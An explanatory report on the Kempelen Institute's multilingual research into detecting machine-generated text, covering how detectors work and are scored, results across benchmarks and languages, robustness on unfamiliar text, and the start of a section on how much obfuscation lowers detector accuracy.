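# The Kempelen Institute's research on detecting machine-generated text across languages

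## How detectors of machine-generated text work and how they are scored

Machine-generated text detection means deciding whether a person or a language model wrote a given text. A language model is a program that uses patterns in very large amounts of writing to predict which word is likely to come next. It can write new text by repeatedly choosing a likely next word. A detector is a program that scores how likely a text is to be machine-generated. The language model that wrote a machine-generated text is called its generator. People usually want detectors to help deal with spam, plagiarism and disinformation.

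The Kempelen Institute of Intelligent Technologies (KInIT) in Bratislava has published research on detecting machine-generated text since 2023, much of it on languages other than English. KInIT is an independent non-profit named after Wolfgang von Kempelen, the eighteenth-century inventor whose chess machine concealed a human player. The computer scientist Mária Bieliková founded it in September 2020 with money from private companies, including the security firm ESET and the bank Tatra banka. By KInIT's count, it grew from 28 people to more than 120 in five years. Grants have since overtaken donations as a source of income. In 2025, 58.7% of income came from grants, 24.4% from basic funding (mainly donations) and 16.9% from work with industry, according to KInIT's *2025 Report* (2026). Its largest project, lorAI, is a six-year European Union project on AI for languages and tasks with little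 data. The partners are the research centres ADAPT in Ireland, DFKI in Germany and CERTH in Greece.

Dominik Macko leads much of the detection work. He previously worked on network security and low-power electronics, according to his KInIT profile page. Robert Moro, Ivan Srba and Jakub Simko are regular co-authors at the institute. Macko has also worked with Dongwon Lee and others at Pennsylvania State University and with Adaku Uchendu of MIT Lincoln Laboratory. Two EU projects against disinformation, VIGILANT and vera.ai, have paid for part of the research.

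People are bad at recognizing machine-generated text without help. Uchendu and colleagues (2021) found that their accuracy was only slightly above random guessing, and Rowan Zellers and colleagues (2019) found that readers considered machine-generated texts more trustworthy than human-written ones. *MULTITuDE* (Macko, Moro and colleagues, 2023), which introduced a benchmark of eleven languages, cites both results. Both predate ChatGPT, and generators have improved a great deal since. Software might do better, but researchers have built and tested most detectors on English. *CEAID* (Macko and Kopál, 2026) calls existing detectors "almost unusable" in other languages, where detection depends on whether patterns learned from English still apply.

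### Three kinds of detector

A statistical detector relies on how predictable a text is to an existing language model. Generators tend to pick words to which a language model gives high probability, and people more often pick words to which it gives low probability. The detector runs the text through a scoring model one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each position the scoring model gives a probability to every token in its vocabulary, and the detector records the probability of the token that actually follows. The simplest score is the average log-likelihood:

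$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log p(x_i \mid x_1,\dots,x_{i-1})$$

Here $N$ is the number of tokens and $p(x_i \mid x_1,\dots,x_{i-1})$ is the probability of token $i$ given everything before it. Dividing by $N$ makes long and short texts comparable. The result is never above zero, and values nearer zero mean a more predictable text. Suppose the four words of a phrase have probabilities 0.5, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.5. Their average natural logarithm is −0.70. If the third word is replaced by one with probability 0.01 and the fourth keeps its probability, the average drops to −1.73. Other statistical detectors use the rank of the actual token in the model's list of candidates, or the entropy, which measures how evenly the model spreads its probability over that list.

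A raw average has an obvious weakness: a human lawyer's standard clause is very predictable too. Eric Mitchell and colleagues got around this in *DetectGPT* (2023) by comparing each text with slightly altered versions of itself. They observed that text sampled from a language model tends to sit near a local peak of that model's probability, so that almost any small rewording makes it less probable. Rewording a human text has no such consistent effect. The procedure has three steps, which *Fast-DetectGPT* (2023) labels perturb, score and compare. A second language model makes many light rewrites of the text by masking and refilling short stretches of it, the scoring model computes the log-probability of the original and of every rewrite, and the detector subtracts the average for the rewrites from the figure for the original:

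$$d(x)=\log p(x)-\mathbb{E}_{\tilde{x}\sim q(\cdot\mid x)}\big[\log p(\tilde{x})\big]$$

In this formula, $x$ is the text, $\tilde{x}$ is a rewrite of it, $q$ is the rewriting model and $p$ is the scoring model. A large positive $d$ suggests that a machine wrote the text. The basic method uses the suspected generator as the scoring model, which an investigator with an anonymous text usually cannot do. The rewriting also makes the method slow. *Fast-DetectGPT* avoids it by using the conditional probabilities of individual tokens.

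Statistical detectors need little or no training, whereas a fine-tuned detector is a language model that developers have trained further on texts labelled "human" or "machine". The developers add a small output layer that turns the model's internal representation of a text into a score between 0 and 1. They train the model on batches of labelled texts, adjusting its weights after each batch to move the scores towards the correct labels, and set some texts aside to check when further training stops helping. Because nobody specifies what the model should look for, it may pick up word choice and rhythm, or just as easily accidental features of the collection, such as topic. At the institute, Macko built the detector mdok by fine-tuning relatively small language models (*mdok of KInIT*, 2025), and it came first in both parts of Voight-Kampff, a 2025 detection competition.

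A commercial black-box detector, such as GPTZero or ZeroGPT, takes a text and returns a verdict, but the vendor discloses neither the model nor the training data. Outsiders can test it only by submitting texts of known origin and counting the mistakes, as Macko and colleagues did with paid subscriptions to both services.

### Counting the mistakes

Most detectors produce a score, and somebody has to choose the threshold above which a text counts as machine-generated. In a hypothetical collection of 100 human texts and 900 machine texts, a detector with a threshold of 0.5 flags 810 of the machine texts and 30 of the human ones.

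The false positive rate (FPR) is the share of human texts wrongly flagged, here 30 out of 100, or 30%. The true positive rate (TPR), or recall, is the share of machine texts correctly flagged, here 810 out of 900, or 90%. Precision is the share of flagged texts that are machine-generated, here 810 out of 840, or 96.4%. Precision is high despite the 30% FPR because machine texts outnumber human ones nine to one, so most flags are correct almost regardless of the detector's quality. Precision would be much lower where machine texts are rare.

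F1 combines precision and TPR in one number, their harmonic mean, which stays low if either of them is low. In counts, it is twice the correct flags divided by twice the correct flags plus both kinds of error:

$$F_1=\frac{2\times 810}{2\times 810+30+90}=0.931$$

The same calculation for the human class starts from the 70 human texts that the detector classified correctly, and gives 140/(140 + 90 + 30) = 0.538. Macro F1 is the unweighted average of the two scores, 0.735, so the 100 human texts count as much as the 900 machine texts.

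The table adds two other thresholds for the same invented detector.

| | Flag everything | Threshold 0.5 | Threshold 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human texts flagged (of 100) | 100 | 30 | 5 |
| Machine texts flagged (of 900) | 900 | 810 | 630 |
| FPR | 100% | 30% | 5% |
| TPR | 100% | 90% | 70% |
| Precision | 90.0% | 96.4% | 99.2% |
| Accuracy (all correct verdicts) | 90.0% | 88.0% | 72.5% |
| F1, machine class | 0.947 | 0.931 | 0.821 |
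| F1, human class | 0 | 0.538 | 0.409 |
| Macro F1 | 0.474 | 0.735 | 0.615 |

Raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.9 saves 25 human writers from being falsely accused but lets another 180 machine texts through. Macro F1 gets worse, though a university deciding whom to discipline might well prefer the higher threshold. The first column shows that accuracy can be misleading, because a detector that flags every text has the highest accuracy of the three even though it cannot tell human and machine texts apart. In tests by Macko and colleagues, several statistical detectors, including DetectGPT, labelled every text as machine-generated and still reached an accuracy of 0.89, with a macro F1 of 0.47.

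Two further measures are calculated from the scores themselves. To draw a receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve, a researcher lowers the threshold from the top of the scale to the bottom and plots TPR against FPR at each step. The area under the curve, AUC ROC, is the chance that a random machine text scores higher than a random human text; 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. If two machine texts score 0.9 and 0.6 and two human texts score 0.7 and 0.2, the machine text scores higher in three of the four possible pairs, so the AUC ROC is 0.75. On news articles from GPT-NeoX, an English-language generator with 20 billion parameters, *DetectGPT* reached 0.95, compared with 0.81 for the best earlier method that needed no training.

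AUC ROC does not depend on any single threshold, so a badly chosen one cannot distort it. For the same reason, it does not measure how the detector performs at the threshold in use, and part of the area comes from thresholds with an unacceptably high FPR. Researchers therefore also report "TPR at 5% FPR", which is the share of machine texts the detector catches when the threshold is set so that it flags 5% of the human texts. For the invented detector, this is 70%. The figure is unreliable when the human sample is small, because with only 100 human texts, for example, the five highest-scoring ones determine the threshold.

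Different kinds of detectors are hard to compare because a statistical score has no natural threshold and a black-box service may return only a verdict. An earlier framework, MGTBench, trained a small classifier on top of each statistical score. Macko and colleagues used it, so the detectors that flagged everything may have failed partly because of that added step, although the team reports that its main conclusions also held with optimal thresholds. Spiegel and Macko (2024) extended MGTBench to build the institute's open framework, *IMGTB*. It lets the user choose between a trained classifier, a preset threshold and a calibrated one, and it compares statistical detectors by their ROC curves without any training. It can also fine-tune language models, and it runs all the chosen detectors on the same dataset from one configuration file. The 2024 version covered only one commercial service,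 GPTZero. In one demonstration, Spiegel and Macko ran three detectors on a collection with no human texts, and all three had a perfect precision of 1.0 because false positives were impossible.

### What predictability and style contribute

A text's predictability and style may both help show whether a person or a machine wrote it. *Interpretable Predictability-Based AI Text Detection* (Skurla, Macko and Simko, 2026) tests how much each adds by rebuilding a system that Piotr Przybyla and colleagues had entered in AuTexTification, a 2023 competition in English and Spanish. Entrants trained their detectors on legal texts, tweets and wiki articles, and the organisers tested them on news and reviews. Roughly half the texts were human and half machine-generated, so random guessing would score a macro F1 of about 0.5.

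The predictability part of the system uses several sizes of GPT-2, an older language model, to compute three numbers for each of the first 128 tokens: the log-probability of the actual token, the log-probability of the most likely token, and the entropy. A small neural network then reads the sequence in both directions and learns from labelled examples which patterns go with machine texts. It uses the inputs of a statistical detector but is trained like a fine-tuned one, and it keeps the variation between tokens that would be lost by averaging.

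Skurla and colleagues added 26 measurements of style to the original's grammatical statistics. The new measurements include the ratio of distinct words to all words, variation in sentence length, the share of repeated word pairs, scores from standard readability formulas, commas per sentence, and the frequency of hedges such as "maybe", which the team counted using hand-made word lists.

| Macro F1, human or machine | English | Spanish |
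|---|---|---|
| Predictability alone | 0.887 | 0.764 |
| Fine-tuned language model alone | 0.564 | 0.551 |
| Both together | 0.810 | 0.717 |
| Grammar and style alone | 0.427 | 0.527 |
| Grammar, style and predictability, newer scoring models | 0.889 | 0.867 |
| mdok | 0.763 | 0.679 |

Nearly all of the detector's performance came from predictability. The fine-tuned model was barely better than chance on genres absent from its training data, and adding it to the predictability network made the results worse. Grammar and style alone scored below chance in English. When the team added the 26 style measurements to a version that already used predictability, macro F1 rose from 0.875 to 0.877 in English and from 0.770 to 0.779 in Spanish, differences no larger than those between repeated training runs. Replacing the old scoring models with newer multilingual ones helped far more in Spanish, raising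 macro F1 from 0.779 to 0.867. Some of that gain may reflect a weak starting point, since the original Spanish models were no longer available and the team had to use substitutes.

A shuffling test led to the same conclusion. Skurla and colleagues shuffled one group of inputs at a time across the texts. Macro F1 fell by 0.407 in English and 0.343 in Spanish when they shuffled the predictability outputs, but by only 0.005 and 0.011 when they shuffled vocabulary variety, the most useful style group. Somewhat surprisingly, a more varied vocabulary tended to push the verdict towards "machine". When the task was to name the generator, the effect of vocabulary variety went in opposite directions for different generators, which makes it a poor candidate for a general marker of machine writing.

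The lead over mdok should be treated with some caution because Skurla and colleagues had tuned their own system at length on this dataset but gave mdok a single standard training run. The generators were also old, from the BLOOM and GPT-3 families, and the study does not show that text from newer models is as easy to detect from word probabilities. On the harder task of identifying which model generated a text, mdok scored higher, with 0.626 to 0.557 in English and 0.670 to 0.542 in Spanish. Its lead was wider on a newer benchmark of the same task in 18 languages, at 0.93 to 0.70.

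## What the multilingual benchmarks show about transfer between languages

The institute's 2023 benchmark, MULTITuDE, tests cross-lingual transfer, meaning how well a detector trained in some languages works in others. Macko and colleagues took human-written news articles in eleven languages from the MassiveSumm collection and gave their headlines to eight generators. These were OpenAI's GPT-3, ChatGPT and GPT-4; Meta's LLaMA, OPT and OPT-IML; and Alpaca and Vicuna, two versions of LLaMA trained further on text from OpenAI's models. Generators that follow instructions received an English prompt asking for a news article in the chosen language, while the rest received only the headline. The team then trimmed the longer texts so that human and machine texts had similar lengths. The dataset has 74,081 texts, 7,992 human-written and 66,089 machine-generated.

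Only English, Spanish and Russian have training texts. The test set adds two relatives of each: German and Dutch for English, Portuguese and Catalan for Spanish, and Ukrainian and Czech for Russian. It also includes Arabic and Chinese, which are unrelated to any of these languages. Czech helps separate the effect of script from that of ancestry, because it is Slavic like Russian but uses the Latin alphabet. Each language has about 300 human test texts and about 300 from each generator.

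The team made 315 detectors by fine-tuning seven existing language models, four multilingual and three English-only. They fine-tuned each model once for every combination of five language settings (English, Spanish, Russian, all three together, and English with three times as many texts) and nine generator settings (each of the eight generators alone, and all eight together).

### Which training languages transfer

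To measure transfer, Macko and colleagues tested each detector with the same generator as in training and changed only the language. The table gives the mean macro F1 of the detectors built on multilingual base models. The tests contain about as many human as machine texts, so a detector that labeled every text as machine-generated would score 0.33.

| Tested on | Trained on English | Spanish | Russian | All three | Triple English |
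|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 0.93 | 0.73 | 0.58 | 0.94 | 0.94 |
| Spanish | 0.70 | 0.93 | 0.69 | 0.94 | 0.72 |
| Russian | 0.71 | 0.84 | 0.95 | 0.96 | 0.71 |
| German | 0.81 | 0.88 | 0.76 | 0.91 | 0.82 |
| Dutch | 0.75 | 0.81 | 0.69 | 0.88 | 0.78 |
| Portuguese | 0.74 | 0.89 | 0.66 | 0.93 | 0.75 |
| Catalan | 0.73 | 0.87 | 0.65 | 0.90 | 0.75 |
| Ukrainian | 0.67 | 0.83 | 0.94 | 0.94 | 0.71 |
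| Czech | 0.68 | 0.80 | 0.79 | 0.86 | 0.73 |
| Arabic | 0.54 | 0.79 | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.56 |
| Chinese | 0.56 | 0.72 | 0.73 | 0.77 | 0.62 |
| Mean of the last eight | 0.69 | 0.83 | 0.76 | 0.88 | 0.71 |

English-trained detectors scored 0.93 on English but averaged 0.69 on the other ten languages. Transfer was generally better between related languages. Detectors trained on Spanish worked well on Portuguese and Catalan, and those trained on Russian worked almost as well on Ukrainian as on Russian. Training on Russian helped much less with Czech, perhaps because Czech uses a different script.

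English does not fit this pattern. Detectors trained on Spanish outperformed those trained on English even on German and Dutch, which are much closer to English, and both differences were statistically significant. Detectors trained on Spanish or Russian also did unusually badly on English. Macko and colleagues suspect, but did not test, that this is because English is often the most common language in the data used to train both generators and detectors, which makes English texts look different to a detector.

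Training on all three languages gave the best result for every language except Ukrainian, where training on Russian alone scored about 0.001 higher. The combined training set was three times as large as a single-language one, so the team tested whether size alone explained the gain by training on a similar number of English texts, about 6,000. On the eight languages that no detector had trained on, tripling the English data raised the average only from 0.69 to 0.71, compared with 0.88 for the three-language mix, so the amount of data alone cannot explain the mix's advantage over English. The team did not run this control for Spanish, and the extra data may explain some of the smaller gap between Spanish (0.83) and the mix (0.88).

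Scores vary widely between individual detectors. Among those trained on English, a multilingual version of the model BERT scored 0.92 on Arabic texts by ChatGPT, while one built on mDeBERTa, a fairly small multilingual model, scored 0.21 on Arabic texts by Alpaca. The Arabic average of 0.54 is therefore not a reliable guide to choosing a single detector.

Detectors also transferred better between related generators. Macko and colleagues compared detectors' scores on each pair of generators and found two groups. The first contained ChatGPT, GPT-4, GPT-3, Alpaca and Vicuna. Detectors that did well on ChatGPT's texts, for example, usually did well on GPT-4's (a correlation of 0.97). The second contained LLaMA, OPT and OPT-IML, and correlations between the two groups were negative. The team points to similar architectures within each group. But Alpaca and Vicuna are LLaMA models further trained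 on text from OpenAI's models, and that training seems a better explanation for why they group with OpenAI's models.

### A macro F1 of 0.85 and its false positives

The best detector on the full test set was mDeBERTa trained on all three languages and all eight generators, with a macro F1 of 0.85. It missed 3.5% of the machine texts and wrongly flagged 26% of the human ones. If those error rates held for 1,000 articles, 100 of them machine-generated, it would flag about 96 machine texts and 235 human ones, so about seven in ten flagged articles would be human-written.

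Part of the problem is that the team used the default threshold of 0.5 for every detector. This detector did usually score machine texts above human ones, with an AUC ROC of 0.961. The training texts from all eight generators also outnumbered the human texts by about eight to one, which may have biased the detector towards the "machine" label.

The same imbalance explains the scores of several statistical detectors. Machine texts make up 88.95% of the test set, so a detector that flags everything has an accuracy of 0.89. Its F1 for the human class is zero, which halves the macro F1:

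$$F_1^{\text{machine}}=\frac{2\times 0.8895\times 1}{0.8895+1}=0.942,\qquad \text{macro } F_1=\frac{0.942+0}{2}=0.471$$

DetectGPT and the detectors based on rank and entropy all scored exactly this. In MGTBench, as noted earlier, a small trained classifier turned each statistical score into a verdict. With default settings and mostly machine-generated training texts, such a classifier can keep its errors low by labelling every text as machine-generated. When the team replaced it with a more carefully tuned one for entropy, macro F1 rose only to 0.49, and the detector still flagged 98% of human texts. The combination of score and classifier failed on this test set, but the scores themselves may still have contained information. AUC ROC could have settled this, but Macko and colleagues did not have it for the statistical detectors. Later benchmarks did report it, and there the statistical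 detectors were clearly better than chance, though well behind fine-tuned ones.

The two commercial services, by contrast, erred mostly by labeling machine texts as human. GPTZero flagged 2.3% of human texts but missed 94% of machine texts. Its macro F1 was 0.56 in English and about 0.10 in each of the other languages, the score a detector would get on this test set by labeling every text human. ZeroGPT missed 57% of machine texts and flagged 17% of human ones. These results are for the 2023 versions of both services, and GPTZero did not claim at the time to handle languages other than English well.

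MULTITuDE is also limited to edited news, and nine of its eleven languages are Indo-European. In its next benchmarks, the institute included a wider range of writing and languages and changed how it scored statistical detectors.

### Social media posts in 22 languages

Social media posts are short, informal and full of slang and emoticons, so a detector has less to work with than in a news article. *MultiSocial* (Macko, Kopal and colleagues, 2024) covers posts in 22 languages from Telegram, Twitter, Discord, WhatsApp and Gab, a network known for toxic content. The posts come from datasets that all date from before 2022, and most from before 2020, so people probably wrote them. Seven generators produced machine versions, bringing the total to 472,097 texts, about 58,000 of them human.

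The machine versions are paraphrases of human posts. The team first tried giving a generator ten sample posts to imitate, or two keywords to include, but some generators misinterpreted the samples, and the keywords led to posts on unrelated subjects. A single paraphrase stayed too close to the original, so the team used three rounds, each starting from the output of the previous one. Paraphrasing keeps the topics of human and machine posts similar, so a detector cannot simply learn which subjects machines write about. It also means that the benchmark does not measure how well detectors recognize posts that a generator writes from scratch.

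All seven detectors fine-tuned on the short texts classified them well despite their length, with an AUC ROC between 0.95 and 0.98. The five statistical detectors reached 0.72 to 0.75, and the best ready-made detector, which other developers had trained on different data, reached 0.76. Three other ready-made detectors scored below 0.5. The fine-tuned detectors also performed well on most of the four languages missing from their training data. One built on Llama 3 reached 0.98 for Slovak, 0.95 for Slovenian, 0.94 for Irish and 0.90 for Scottish Gaelic, although the Scottish Gaelic test set has only 219 texts.

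Statistical detectors can perform worse when languages are pooled. LLM-Deviation reached 0.94 for Hungarian, 0.93 for Czech and 0.80 for English, but only 0.75 for all languages together, which is below its score in 20 of the 22 languages. This is probably because the scoring model predicts human text better in some languages than in others. A level of predictability that suggests machine-generated text in Czech may then be normal for human text in another language, so a single threshold cannot suit both. The same problem may have lowered the statistical detectors' results on MULTITuDE, where one classifier had to handle all eleven languages.

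To test transfer, Macko and colleagues repeated the MULTITuDE comparison on Telegram posts, again training detectors on English, Spanish, Russian and a mix of the three. This time they kept the total number of training texts the same by taking a third of the mix from each language. Detectors trained on the mix had a mean AUC ROC of 0.91, against 0.87 for English, 0.86 for Spanish and 0.84 for Russian. The mix helped most with languages unrelated to the training languages. For Chinese, the mean rose from 0.73 with any single language to 0.86. Since the amount of data was equal, the gain must come from the variety of languages. But the benefit was clear only for base models that generate text one token at a time. The other three, including mDeBERTa, showed no statistically significant difference in any language.

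English was about as good a starting point as Spanish here, with equal scores for Dutch (0.84) and nearly equal scores for German (0.88 and 0.89). The warning against using English by default therefore did not carry over from news to Telegram, at least on this measure. The choice of measure could be part of the reason. A detector may rank German texts correctly but place most of them on the wrong side of a threshold that suits English, which would lower macro F1 but not AUC ROC. The two benchmarks also differ in their texts, generators and base models, so comparing them cannot show which change made the difference.

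The platform mattered as much as the language. Detectors trained on Telegram averaged 0.95 across all five platforms, while those trained on Discord averaged 0.88 and dropped to 0.82 on Twitter. The team suggests that Telegram posts vary more in length and form. Discord posts were the easiest to classify. Gab posts were the hardest, perhaps because of their vulgar and hostile language.

*BLUFF* (Lucas, Murtagh-White and colleagues, 2026), a later study with several of the same partners, extended testing to nearly 80 languages. It found F1 scores up to 25.3% lower in languages with little digital text, though its benchmark also covers detecting false content.

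### Combinations of training languages for Central Europe

In *CEAID*, Macko and Kopál tested many combinations of training languages, which neither MULTITuDE nor MultiSocial had done. They studied seven Central European languages: Croatian, Czech, German, Hungarian, Polish, Slovak and Slovenian. Their data combined news articles from a later version of MULTITuDE with posts from MultiSocial. Slovak and Slovenian had too few posts for training, which left five languages and $2^5-1=31$ combinations. They fine-tuned four base models on each combination, always with 3,944 texts divided evenly among the chosen languages, and tested them on balanced samples from all seven languages.

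| Training languages | Mean AUC ROC, all seven languages | Slovak | Slovenian |
|---|---|---|---|
| All five | 0.967 | 0.969 | 0.941 |
| German, Hungarian, Polish | 0.966 | 0.969 | 0.953 |
| German, Polish | 0.966 | 0.967 | 0.951 |
| Czech, German | 0.966 | 0.973 | 0.951 |
| Polish | 0.954 | 0.958 | 0.945 |
| German | 0.946 | 0.959 | 0.934 |
| Croatian | 0.933 | 0.942 | 0.859 |

The detector trained on all five languages ranked first, and the one trained only on Croatian ranked last. The difference of 0.034 between them is statistically significant, but about two thirds of the differences between combinations are not. Every single-language detector ranked in the bottom ten, and nine of the top ten combinations included German. Training on more than two languages helped little, as German and Polish together performed almost the same as all five. The top detector also had an advantage because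 its training covered five of the seven test languages. On Slovak and Slovenian, which no detector was trained on, smaller combinations did slightly better than all five.

Detection did not always transfer well between related languages. Croatian and Slovenian are neighbouring South Slavic languages, yet in *CEAID* Croatian was the worst single training language for Slovenian, well behind German. In MULTITuDE, by contrast, Russian had transferred almost perfectly to Ukrainian. All seven languages in *CEAID* use the Latin alphabet, so script cannot explain the Croatian result, and Macko and Kopál offer no other cause.

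The differences between detector types were much larger. The best fine-tuned version of each base model scored between 0.96 and 0.98. Among statistical detectors, Fast-DetectGPT scored 0.79, Binoculars 0.77 and LLM-Deviation 0.69. (Binoculars compares how two related language models score a text.) Three ready-made detectors scored between 0.56 and 0.67. The fine-tuned detectors were trained on texts from the same sources and largely the same generators as the test texts, so their lead would probably be smaller on texts from elsewhere. The statistical detectors' scores also varied widely by generator. Fast-DetectGPT, for example, scored 0.97 on texts from Llama 2 but only 0.63 on those from Mistral.

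*CEAID* reports AUC ROC, so its 0.967 is not comparable with MULTITuDE's macro F1 of 0.85. MULTITuDE's best detector already had an AUC ROC of 0.961, so the difference between 0.85 and 0.967 does not show three years of progress. At its default threshold, that detector flagged 26% of human texts as machine-generated.

### Identifying the generator across languages

A harder task is authorship attribution, which means identifying which model wrote a text. *Authorship Attribution in Multilingual Machine-Generated Texts* (La Cava, Macko and colleagues, 2025) tested it on news in 18 languages from the later version of MULTITuDE. Systems had to choose among seven generators and a human author, so random guessing would score a macro F1 of 0.125. The institute's detector mdok, trained on all 18 languages, scored 0.93, while a system that combined nine statistical scores reached 0.45.

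Transfer was much weaker than in the two-way task:

| Macro F1 of mdok, tested on | Trained on English | Trained on Spanish | Trained on Russian |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 18 languages | 0.36 | 0.52 | 0.68 |
| German | – | 0.68 | 0.73 |
| Portuguese | – | 0.84 | 0.72 |
| Hungarian | – | 0.43 | 0.70 |
| Arabic | 0.10 | 0.21 | 0.42 |

Some of the fall from 0.93 must come from having less training data, since the 18-language training set was 18 times as large as a single-language one. Data size does not affect the comparison between English, Spanish and Russian, which had almost equal numbers of texts. La Cava and colleagues suggest that Russian's many word endings lead a system to learn deeper patterns than English does, and they found similar results for other Slavic languages. Eight of the 18 test languages are Slavic, which favours this conclusion, but Russian also did better than Spanish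 for Hungarian and Arabic, so similarity between related languages does not fully explain the results.

On languages missing from the training data, systems often confused generators that have similar architectures, such as Llama 2 and Vicuna. Human texts were among the easiest to identify, which suggests that a system may still correctly label a text as machine-generated even when it names the wrong model.

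### An outside test on Kazakh

All these studies come from the institute or its partners, and they often reuse the same data. In October 2026, Mansur Ozaman of Nazarbayev University in Astana published *Unchecked or Falsely Accused?*, an independent evaluation of detection in Kazakh, a Turkic language that none of the institute's training sets include. Ozaman (2026) used the base model mDeBERTa and several of the same statistical methods as the institute, but did not test its detectors. His dataset has 3,811 human passages from before ChatGPT and 5,597 passages that nine generators wrote, continued, edited or translated.

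Five public detectors trained on English failed on Kazakh text. One flagged 81% of human passages, and another flagged nothing. Ozaman then reset each detector's threshold to flag 1% of a separate sample of Kazakh human texts, but none caught more than 1.3% of machine texts. Badly chosen thresholds were not the main problem, because the scores hardly differed between human and machine texts.

The performance of statistical detectors depended on the scoring model. Binoculars had an AUC ROC of 0.93 with a recent model from Google's Gemma family but 0.51, no better than guessing, with one from Alibaba's Qwen family. Even with the Gemma model, it caught only half of the machine texts from the main generators at the 1% setting.

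After fine-tuning on Kazakh, mDeBERTa reached an almost perfect AUC ROC of 0.998. At the default threshold, however, it flagged 7.6% of human passages as machine-generated, and 24.4% when Ozaman cut them to their first 50 words. He attributes this partly to the training data, where machine texts were shorter than human ones, so the detector learned to associate brevity with machine writing. Setting the threshold on held-out human texts reduced the false positive rate to 0.8%, while the detector still caught 98.8% of texts from the generators it had trained on. It caught only 47% of texts from KazLLM and 63% from Sherkala, two models adapted to Kazakh that were absent from its training data.

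A change of script also hindered detection. Kazakh is mainly written in Cyrillic, but Kazakhstan is moving to a Latin alphabet. When Ozaman converted machine-generated texts to the new alphabet, the recalibrated mDeBERTa detected none of them. Converting them back before scoring restored the detection rate to 99%.

When he checked 52 of the human passages in the finished dataset, he judged only 33 to be valid, and some of the rest read like machine translation. The human passages are also excerpts from web pages, while the machine texts are complete compositions. A classifier that used only surface features such as punctuation, digits and sentence length reached an AUC ROC of 0.979, so some of mDeBERTa's success probably reflects the form of the texts rather than who wrote them.

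## How well detectors hold up on unfamiliar and altered text

A detector can be almost perfect on texts like those in its training data but nearly useless on others. In *Increasing the Robustness of the Fine-tuned Multilingual Machine-Generated Text Detectors*, Macko, Moro and Srba (2025) fine-tuned mDeBERTa on the institute's news and social media collections. On texts set aside for testing, the resulting detector reached an AUC ROC of 0.994 for news articles and 0.975 for social media posts. On a mixture of 18 other datasets, it reached only 0.550, which is barely better than guessing.

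The team attributes the drop to overfitting, in which a model learns patterns specific to its training data. Only seven generators produced the machine texts in each of the institute's collections, so a detector can reduce its errors by learning patterns particular to those seven, or the length and layout typical of one source. The texts set aside for testing share these patterns, so an ordinary test does not expose the problem.

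The mixture, called MIX, has about 200,000 texts in seven languages from more than 75 generators. It includes tweets, short stories, encyclopedia articles and scientific passages, and many of its generators are older models such as GPT-2. Genre, source and generator all change at once, so the result does not show which change lowered detector performance the most.

At a false positive rate of 5%, the detector caught none of the machine texts in MIX. No usable threshold brought the rate that low, presumably because the detector gave its highest possible score to more than 5% of the human texts.

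### Training for unfamiliar text

To make detectors more robust, the team first widened the training data. It combined news and social media texts in 44 languages from 16 generators, which left about 981,000 texts after it removed duplicates. Before that step, the machine texts included about 120,000 news articles that software had altered to hide their origin. The team left out altered human texts because a human text rewritten by a machine is no longer clearly human or machine-written.

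The team also balanced the number of human and machine texts. The original collections had about seven machine texts for every human one, much like MULTITuDE. The team removed most of this imbalance by adding human texts, and the rest by repeating some of them during training.

Macko and colleagues also changed how they chose which version of the detector to keep. Training software saves a version of the model at regular intervals, and developers usually keep the one that does best on held-out texts from the training collection, which can favour an overfitted version. The team instead kept the version that did best on MIX2k, a sample of 2,000 texts from MIX. This gave the chosen version some advantage on the full MIX test, even though it never trained on those texts. The team's other unfamiliar test set, from the SemEval-2024 competition, does not have this problem.

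For models with more than two billion parameters, the team used QLoRA, a cheap method of fine-tuning that Tim Dettmers and colleagues introduced in 2023. QLoRA stores the model's existing weights in 4 bits each, instead of the usual 16, and leaves them unchanged. Training adjusts only two small matrices added to each large one:

$$W' = W + \frac{\alpha}{r}BA$$

Here $W$ is an existing matrix with $d$ rows and $k$ columns, $B$ has $d$ rows and $r$ columns, and $A$ has $r$ rows and $k$ columns. The constant $\alpha$ scales the correction. The team set $r$ to 64 and $\alpha$ to 16. For a matrix of 4,096 by 4,096, training adjusts about 524,000 numbers, or 3% of the 16.8 million in the full matrix. This reduction let the team fine-tune Gemma-2-9b, a Google model with nine billion parameters, on a single graphics processor.

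| | News, AUC ROC | Social media, AUC ROC | MIX, AUC ROC | SemEval, AUC ROC | MIX, TPR at 5% FPR | SemEval, TPR at 5% FPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| mDeBERTa, ordinary training | 0.994 | 0.975 | 0.550 | 0.831 | 0% | 0% |
| mDeBERTa, new recipe | 0.996 | 0.954 | 0.667 | 0.867 | 5% | 68% |
| Qwen2-0.5B, new recipe | 0.979 | 0.958 | 0.650 | 0.843 | 0% | 0% |
| Qwen2-1.5B, new recipe | 0.988 | 0.955 | 0.759 | 0.939 | 31% | 83% |
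| Yi-1.5-6B, new recipe | 0.975 | 0.947 | 0.817 | 0.892 | 0% | 0% |
| Gemma-2-9b, new recipe | 0.991 | 0.956 | 0.890 | 0.945 | 52% | 83% |

In the two mDeBERTa rows, which share a base model, the recipe raised AUC ROC on MIX from 0.550 to 0.667, but the detector still caught only 5% of machine texts at 5% FPR, which is no better than chance. The ordinary detector had already trained on both news and social media in many languages, so the gain must come mainly from the extra human texts, the altered texts and how the team chose the version. The team did not test these separately.

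Replacing mDeBERTa with Gemma raised the score on MIX by a further 0.223, almost twice the gain from the recipe. Macko and colleagues did not train Gemma without the recipe, so it is unclear how much the recipe contributed to Gemma's score. Model size was not the only factor. Yi-1.5-6B is four times as large as Qwen2-1.5B and had a higher AUC ROC on MIX, but at a 5% false positive rate it detected none of the machine-generated text, while the smaller model detected 31%.

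The recipe reduced performance only slightly on familiar news but more on social media, where mDeBERTa's true positive rate at a 5% false positive rate fell from 89% to 78%. Gemma's was 84%.

Even Gemma's threshold did not transfer well to other text. At a threshold of 0.5, Gemma wrongly flagged 4% of human texts in the news collection but 22% in MIX, where it also missed 14% of machine texts. Anyone who set the threshold on familiar news would therefore badly underestimate false accusations elsewhere.

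### Deliberately altered text

Obfuscation means altering a text so that its authorship is harder to detect. In *Authorship Obfuscation in Multilingual Machine-Generated Text Detection*, Macko, Moro and colleagues (2024) tested 37 detectors on altered versions of the machine texts in MULTITuDE. They used ten automated methods but left two out of the main comparison because those two often damaged the text. The table gives the average fall in AUC ROC for fine-tuned detectors, by training language.

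| Training language | Fall across all 11 languages | Fall on English texts |
|---|---|---|
| English | 14.7% | 3.9% |
| Spanish | 8.3% | 21.5% |
| Russian | 7.1% | 17.1% |
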